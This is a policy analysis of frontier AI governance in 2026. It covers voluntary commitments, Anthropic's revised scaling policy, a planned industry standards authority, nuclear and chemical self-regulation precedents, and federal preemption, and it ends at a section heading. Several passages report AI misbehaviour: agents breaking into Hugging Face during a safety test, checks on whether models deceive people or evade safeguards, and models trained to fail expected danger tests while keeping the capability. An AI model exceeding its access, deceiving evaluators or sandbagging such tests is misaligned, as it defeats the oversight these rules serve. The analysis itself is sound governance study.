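The White House commitments of 2023 came close to the unverified promise in the game. The companies made them in public, but nobody was responsible for checking them and there was no fine for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. The 16 companies they scored were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

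The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so the promise to guard model weights meant little for them. The promises also differed in scope, since those of the eight companies that joined in September 2023 covered models more powerful than the company's own best, rather than the industry's best. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor companies. Outsiders could not tell a broken promise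 from one kept in private, and presumably neither could a rival deciding whether to keep its own.

The scores are weaker evidence that competition makes companies careless. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), which include the companies racing hardest. They probably also had more safety staff and public attention. The poor result on protecting model weights fits the argument better, since customers can't see that precaution, but companies would get the same score if they were just keeping their security measures secret.

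Under the companies' own frameworks, a cautious company could lose months to a test result that would not delay its rival at all. A model might, for example, make it much easier for a novice to produce a known pathogen without being indispensable to the attack. Under OpenAI's framework of late 2025, that model would probably have counted as "High", and OpenAI would have held it back until it had adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a similar finding could affect training as well as release. If Anthropic did not yet have the required security against theft, it was to pause training on any model at least as capable. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, the model would have fallen short of the highest risk level. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained no conditions for halting a release.

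### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and named competition as the main reason. This decision is the most direct evidence for the argument from competition, although Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion.

Since September 2023 Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2 of the policy set two danger levels for weapons of mass destruction. The lower level required ASL-3, which covered misuse and theft by non-state groups. The higher level was substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard in time, it would use interim measures that gave the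 same assurance. If those failed too, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

The exception for less careful competitors was in a footnote. If such a competitor posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI, the exception had once been narrower. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe.

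Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if a model could help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand state-backed thieves, but the company itself promises only protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it already had.

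Three further commitments depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them, and delay if it has to.
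- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic also now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public but not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. The report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it.

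Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter. The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help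 from national security agencies. Williams and Freund report that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it into very costly safeguards or a pause.

Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported for CNN that the company was replacing self-imposed guardrails with a nonbinding framework. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They also thought an actual pause would have warned everyone else more credibly than a Risk Report admitting high risk. They said some people had believed the pause was a firm promise, and Anthropic had not corrected them. They worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without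 increasing their reporting. If collective action was the real problem, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

They still came to a fairly favourable view, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, its existing safeguards stayed in place, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic has since softened the change a little, revising the policy in April to add that it may consider pausing in other cases too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which does not oblige it to pause.

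California's SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it did not prevent the revision, since it lets companies rewrite their frameworks. In any case, Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

The most important change may be to what Anthropic does when it lacks information about its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that it used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors are careful or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. Its promise to match careful competitors closely resembles the mutual promise in the two-company game, but without the auditor. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether those conditions apply. A common standard with outside checks could supply much of that information.

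Anthropic's other reasons support common rules less strongly. If biology tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, they can't show it under a common standard either. Anthropic's experience also suggests that companies can do a good deal without common rules when the cost is manageable. The company reports that it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

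### Comparable results and shared audits

A single standard would help even if companies felt no pressure to cut corners. If two developers each announce that a model is below their biological danger level, nobody can tell from this which model is safer, because the developers may have used different tests and levels. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

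Auditors would also benefit. Under the September accord, six companies are each to write their own internal standards and hire an outside auditor. An auditor who moved from one company to the next would have to learn a new set of rules, and could report only on whether each company had followed its own. With a common standard, the same checks would work at all six, and auditors would have a larger market. Williams and Freund suggest that a company's commitment to work with outside reviewers would encourage reviewing organisations to form, and a duty on every developer would presumably encourage more.

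A common standard could also stop companies from choosing the most lenient test, by naming the test in advance. Suppose a model is so close to the danger threshold that it has an even chance of passing any single test. A company that runs three independent tests and relies on the most favourable result will clear the model 87.5 percent of the time. The company may do this in good faith, believing that the other two tests were badly designed.

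### Weak rules, shared mistakes and outsiders

If every company has to agree to a standard, the standard can be no stricter than the least careful company will accept. More careful companies may then lower their own practices to that level, because customers and officials treat compliance as good enough. The record of self-regulation in other industries gives some support to this concern.

One reply is to take away the veto, by letting a majority decide or by giving a regulator the power to order improvements, as FERC can with NERC. Another is to make the standard a minimum that companies may exceed. But a minimum removes competitive pressure only on the precautions it requires. In the two-company game, a fine for skipping the basic tests would not stop the companies from skipping the expensive ones to get ahead. The rule has to cover the precautions that companies are tempted to skip, and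 objections about the cost to smaller firms are strongest for those same precautions.

A common test could also spread one mistake to every company. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and Williams and Freund warn the industry against settling on one approach too early. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each test has a one in five chance of missing the danger. The chance that all five companies miss it is about 0.03 percent if their tests are separate and fully independent, but 20 percent if they share one test.

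However, the chance that at least one company misses the danger is 67 percent with separate tests and 20 percent with a shared one. If a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared test is safer. Separate tests help mainly when a company that spots the danger warns the others and they act on the warning. A standard could get some of both advantages by requiring the shared test and encouraging companies to run their own as well.

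A rival who does not join is harder to deal with. Anthropic's fear was that a careful company would fall behind and leave the field to a careless one. How serious this is depends on what the careless one wants, as the race model can show. With two teams, μ and *e* both at 1, and neither team aware of any capabilities, half of the races end in disaster if there is no rule. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when a rule binds only one team, but it follows from their assumptions. If that team is held to a safety level of 0.9, the free team's best choice is about 0.75, because a small advantage is enough to make it the likely winner and cutting safety further mostly adds to its own danger. The free team then wins about 64 percent of the races, and the overall chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent. Even the team under the rule is better off than in the open race.

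That result depends on the free team fearing a disaster as much as its rival does. If it ignores the danger and takes no precautions, it wins more than 99 percent of the time, and every win is a disaster. A rule that binds only some companies could therefore work quite well when the others are merely competitive, but very badly when one is reckless. Legislators can cover a domestic company that refuses to sign by applying the rule to everyone who sells in their market. A developer that trains and sells its models abroad would still escape the rule unless its own government adopted a similar one.

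## The case for starting with an industry standards body

The fastest route to a common standard may be to let the companies that train frontier models write one now, then make it law once it has worked in practice. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the best-known version of this proposal in July 2026. Within about two months, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body to carry out part of it.

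Supporters first point to the expertise that regulation requires. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a regulator has to know how its developer trained it and drew out its abilities, and much of that information is secret or known only to the people who did the work. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) adds that government rules on pay and hiring make it hard to attract people who could interpret such information. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director; *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported in July that its head had resigned after about three months. An industry-funded body could match the companies’ salaries.

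An industry body could also move faster than a government agency. It needs no statute, so it could start within months and replace outdated tests every quarter, far more often than agencies normally review the standards in their rules.

Supporters also want to try out a test before anyone has to pass it. If a voluntary biological test misses dangerous models, the standards body can correct it in the next revision. If the test were already law, those models would have official clearance until someone amended the rule. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a similar order of work. The institute wants to help developers establish good practice, not to mandate requirements, and that practice could later inform formal standards.

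### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and highly paid staff.

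The body would decide which developers to cover by testing their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights were public. Models with lower scores, including most of those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Frontier Labs would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect their systems and fund safety research.

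This is a more direct measure than training compute because it measures what a model can do. But Hassabis also wants the body to update the thresholds as AI improves. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, when better models exist. If the body kept raising the thresholds so that only the leading few models met them, a slower developer could eventually release that model without any review. The body would need a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities as well as one that rises with the frontier.

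At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. (Kahn says at least 30 days, but in the essay 30 is the maximum.) The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests relevant to national security, such as the biological one. It would also check whether models try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. A bad result would not yet stop a release.

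The developers would help design these first tests, so they would know much of what was in them. Hassabis wants the body to become skilled enough to write "held-out" tests, which developers do not see in advance. These are meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on a test because its training prepared it for those particular questions. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could instead train a model to fail the questions the developer expects while leaving the underlying ability in place. So the tests would be easiest to game in the years when the body was using them to show that its procedure worked.

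Once the procedure was "shown to be effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the US market. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough, which would raise antitrust questions.

The proposal gives no date for making the tests compulsory, no measure of their effectiveness and no official to decide whether they had met it. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now leads the safety research nonprofit LawZero. Bengio accepts the voluntary start on pragmatic grounds but insists on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Without a roadmap, a company that disliked the mandatory system could always say that the tests needed more work, and it would often be right because the science is young.

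A review shortly before release also comes too late for some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, before any customer could misuse them. The AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Some of the practices Hassabis recommends, such as strong internal security, would help, but they would be voluntary.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

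The proposal quickly won support from people who seldom agree. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI adviser and generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

For a few weeks the administration seemed willing to supply the federal oversight that Hassabis wanted. In July, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent regulator with industry input (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Kahn, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also have supervised the new body. Officials then circulated a draft executive order (*Trump Administration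 Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, The Information), but progress on it had reportedly stopped by August 28 (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg also advised Trump against it. The fullest account of what followed is a Chinese article by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The body would therefore have no supervisor, although the three companies had originally wanted one.

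OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

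The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Accreditation could be useful soon, because the six companies in the September accord are about to hire outside auditors and have no common way to judge who is qualified.

The working group had not settled several basic points by late September:

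- **Membership.** The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. The group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though it could cover them later if their models reached the threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the scheme would shut competitors out of writing the rules.
- **Testing.** Some members wanted the Authority to run tests of its own in addition to CAISI's, because they doubted that CAISI had the resources for the job. The group had not agreed how to divide the work.
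- **Enforcement.** Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out what powers the body would have.

The group was also discussing possible chief executives or chairs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. It had considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, for scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on the list.

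No public report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the companies in the September accord are working to meet its January deadline for internal standards. Each may therefore finish its own rules before the Authority produces common ones, and the Authority would then have to persuade the companies to change theirs.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is private, but federal securities law requires practically every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, along with their brokers. It has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, and the money comes from industry fees.

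FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and staff supervision, and files them with the SEC. A minor change takes effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. A substantial change goes out for public comment and takes effect only after the SEC approves it, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative. It requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

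FINRA examines member firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine firms, make them repay customers, and suspend or expel them. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority (reports of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by federal law | Undecided, and no law requires it |
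| Rules | FINRA writes them; the SEC approves and can change them | The Authority writes them; no public approval |
| Inspection | FINRA examines firms and can demand their records | Accredited outside auditors; the Authority's own testing role is undecided |
| Discipline | Fines, repayment, suspension, expulsion | No stated powers |
| Appeal | Inside FINRA, then the SEC, then the courts | No stated procedure |
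| Supervisor | The SEC | None |

The Authority would resemble FINRA in its funding and industry expertise, but so far it has hardly any of FINRA's powers. A brokerage that FINRA expels has to stop trading, whereas a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models and would mainly damage its reputation. In the two-company game, the Authority could provide the auditor but could not impose the fine.

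Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. A president who controlled the regulator could favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones. But this is a reason to give the regulator some independence from the president, and it leaves open who would correct the Authority if its members wrote weak rules.

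Even under SEC supervision, FINRA has a mixed record. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, which FINRA's predecessor then ran, almost never quoted certain popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labeled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

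Thomas concedes many of these faults but points out that the SEC has repeatedly compared the model with alternatives and judged its advantages to be greater. An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members instead of thousands, so a supervisor could watch each one closely. But each member would also be far more powerful than a typical brokerage, so Thomas would protect whistleblowers, add independent directors alongside the companies' representatives, and have Congress create an agency with final authority over rules and penalties.

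Under Thomas's design, a model that scored above a set threshold on a biological benchmark would have to undergo further specified tests before release. If its developer released it without them, the self-regulatory organisation could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law, and the agency could sue if the organisation did nothing. This design would address the problem of competition much better than the planned Authority does. However, membership would be compulsory from the start and Congress would have to act first, which gives up the voluntary route's main advantage, that companies can begin without a new law.

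### Constitutional limits on private regulators

A purely voluntary Authority would raise few constitutional problems, because it would use no government power. The constitutional difficulty arises at Hassabis's last step, when a private body's test would decide who may sell a model in the United States.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, set wages and hours for everyone else. The Court objected to giving private parties power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission made the decision. Since then, courts have mostly asked whether the private body is truly subordinate to a public one.

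A federal appeals court applied that test strictly to horse racing in 2022. Congress had authorised a private authority to write racing safety rules, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not modify the rules. The court found this arrangement unconstitutional and contrasted it with the SEC's freedom to change FINRA's rules. Congress then gave the FTC the power to modify the racing rules.

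*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned whether FINRA could discipline a member by expelling it before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine, a small brokerage, of defying an order to stop certain practices, and tried to expel it through a fast procedure. Alpine argued that the Constitution did not allow a private body to put it out of business this way, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the argument would probably succeed. The court let FINRA continue the case but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. The court did not decide whether FINRA's officers must be appointed the way federal officials are.

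*Alpine* suggests that a private frontier AI body's refusal to let a company release its main product might also need government review before taking effect. That review could delay a refusal meant to stop a dangerous release quickly. Congress could let the supervising agency make the emergency decision, while the private body does the testing and recommends a result. A court might uphold a temporary suspension where it would strike down an expulsion, but no court has settled that for AI.

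The supervising agency would also need authority over AI. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, although FERC has very similar authority over the electricity industry's NERC. But the SEC's powers concern securities. An executive order could ask the SEC to oversee a voluntary AI body, but a compulsory test for biological risk would almost certainly need a new statute, so starting with industry only postpones the need for Congress to act.

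### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators' institute

Two American industries set up their own safety programmes after a disaster, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and reported on their own progress. In the programme's first decade the association required no outside audit and expelled no members for failing to comply.

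*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using the emissions data that chemical plants had to report to the federal government. It compared members with other chemical companies over roughly a decade, adjusting for differences such as size and type of business. It found no good evidence that the programme had sped up members' improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted companies that wanted the reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

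Later findings are more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) also found that the programme did not help, and that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI standard should work best for precautions that protect the developer itself, such as guarding model weights, and worst for those that mainly protect other people.

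The nuclear industry built a stronger organization after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and keeps the detailed report confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's grades. Poor grades can raise a company's insurance costs.

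American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had no more than about one. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000. INPO accounts for only part of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and electricity markets gave owners new reasons to keep plants running. Both INPO and the NRC also missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002.

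Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known study of INPO, explains its influence partly by the fact that a bad accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The NRC's power mattered just as much, because INPO could embarrass a utility but needed a regulator behind it to deal with one that would not listen. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's management to its board, and the two most senior executives soon left.

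Both programmes had broad membership and each began after a frightening accident, so neither fact can explain the difference. INPO's inspectors entered the plants, a bad grade cost money, and a public agency could close a reactor. Responsible Care had none of these in the years King and Lenox examined. INPO also had an advantage that no AI body can copy. Most utilities then were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and would be asked to show their methods to rivals.

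AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's exposure, since a catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring restrictions on all models. The planned Authority could copy INPO's inspections and confidential grades without a new law, and insurers could refuse to cover a developer with a failing grade. But insurance would probably influence AI developers less than it did reactor operators, because insurers have little experience with which to price AI catastrophes. And no federal agency can yet shut down a model the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

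### Critics and the problem of waiting for Congress

Many critics reject the whole approach. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reports. Kahn quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who called self-regulation "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation that changes the race itself.

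According to 李, someone who took part in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that they doubted industry bodies like it solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to respond to public concern. The Forum's history lends this doubt some support. Three years after it was founded, three of its four founders are planning a second body with overlapping aims, and the industry still has no common pass mark for a biological test.

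Supporters reply that the realistic alternative in 2026 was no federal standard. When the September accord was signed, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made Congress's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Trump was content to rely on the companies, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Supporters argue that a voluntary body would at least produce tested procedures and trained auditors, which Congress could use when it was ready. NERC's standards were useful in this way after the 2003 blackout.

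This is a good argument for starting with an industry body, but a weaker one for asking legislators to wait. The Democratic victory in November made federal legislation more likely, although a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Legislators could set the date and conditions for the compulsory step while the voluntary tests were still under way, which would meet Bengio's objection. If the companies asked for such a deadline, it would be easier to believe that they saw the voluntary stage as temporary.

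The Authority's standards could become partly binding before Congress acted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they take account of industry-consensus best practices. If a developer promised in its framework not to release any model that failed the Authority's biological test, California could enforce that promise until the developer revised the framework.

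## The case for one federal standard in place of state laws

If California can give an industry test legal force, New York and Illinois can do the same with a different test. Supporters of a single federal standard want Congress to set the rules for the whole country and bar states from adding to them. Many of them accept binding rules for frontier developers. They disagree with people who want to leave the states free mainly over one clause of the statute, which decides whether a state may require more than the federal standard does.

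### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can name the state laws it wants to displace (express preemption). If the statute is silent or unclear, a court may still infer that Congress meant to displace state laws (implied preemption).

Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to test whether a model helps novices make a known pathogen, and to publish the result. One state wants more. It forbids companies to release a model there until an independent laboratory has run such a test and the model has passed. What happens to this invented rule depends on the wording of the federal statute:

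- If the statute lets states impose stricter requirements, it is a floor. The state rule stands, and a developer has to meet both.
- If no state may impose any requirement on the biological testing of frontier models, the statute is a ceiling. The state rule is void, even though the federal law has no pass mark of its own.
- Some ceilings forbid only requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The state then loses its laboratory and its pass mark, but it can copy the federal duty into its own law and enforce it.
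- If the statute doesn't mention state law, the developer can sue and a court decides.

In that last case, the court would ask whether Congress had regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about nuclear safety in 1983, though it still let California block new reactors on economic grounds. The court would also ask whether a company could obey both laws, which a company could do here by running both tests.

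The harder question is whether the state rule would obstruct what Congress intended. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The claim failed even though the statute had a clause preserving liability under state common law. An AI developer could similarly argue that Congress required publication instead of setting a pass mark so that companies would make the final decision. Legislators who want the federal standard to be a floor that states can exceed therefore have to say so clearly.

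### The argument for a single national rule

A developer usually trains one model and offers it over the internet to the whole country. It could block users in one state, but it would lose their business, so a large state's rule tends to become everyone's rule, and Texans live with a standard that Californians wrote. The Constitution does little to prevent this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A single national rule would therefore have to come from Congress.

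The dangers are national too, since a pathogen released in one state would not stay there. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not in effect make national security decisions for the whole country. States would also find it hard to make those decisions well. To judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps weapon-makers find difficult, and the government classifies much of that knowledge. Federal testers have access to it, but state laboratories generally don't.

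Conflicting state requirements also take up effort that could go into safety. If three states require reports on the same accident in different formats and by different deadlines, the staff who understand the accident spend their time on extra paperwork that doesn't make the model safer.

Preemption may also be politically necessary for any federal standard, because many Republicans and companies will accept federal duties only if state laws give way. The history of the main House proposal supports this. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemptive AI bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had helped persuade her.

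### OpenAI's blueprint and its September statement

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes a federal standard modeled on state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois have already passed broadly similar laws, and Congress would apply their common requirements nationwide. Companies would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would then preempt state laws that regulate the same risks, but states could still regulate subjects such as child protection and electricity.

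On testing, the blueprint would do more than copy state laws. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, freedom to hire and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would need it to evaluate them before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

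Under this plan, the hypothetical state rule would disappear and nothing with the same effect would replace it. If CAISI found that a model gave novices real help with a pathogen, the company could still release it. The published findings would be embarrassing and might count against the company in a later lawsuit, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, but that is much weaker than requiring models to pass a test before release. The plan also depends heavily on funding, because models could be released untested if CAISI lacked the staff to meet the deadline.

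OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties only as fast as it gains the people and equipment to perform them. This is sensible for the first few years but less convincing as a reason for the permanent limit. The blueprint allows CAISI to gain new responsibilities, but it sets no date or condition for giving it the power to block.

OpenAI went further on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane also asked governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. Under the proposal, developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

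OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were headed to the governor. They covered organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, companion chatbots for children, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in its models' abilities.

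The statement did not mention preemption, but OpenAI had not clearly dropped the idea. Lehane still presented state laws as a way to make progress "until Congress acts", preferred federal rules for independent assessment, and pointed to the blueprint as the path to a national framework. The statement also did not propose letting CAISI block a release. It is hard to see how a government could set a threshold for stopping development if its testers can only make recommendations, and OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the threshold.

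### The Great American AI Act draft

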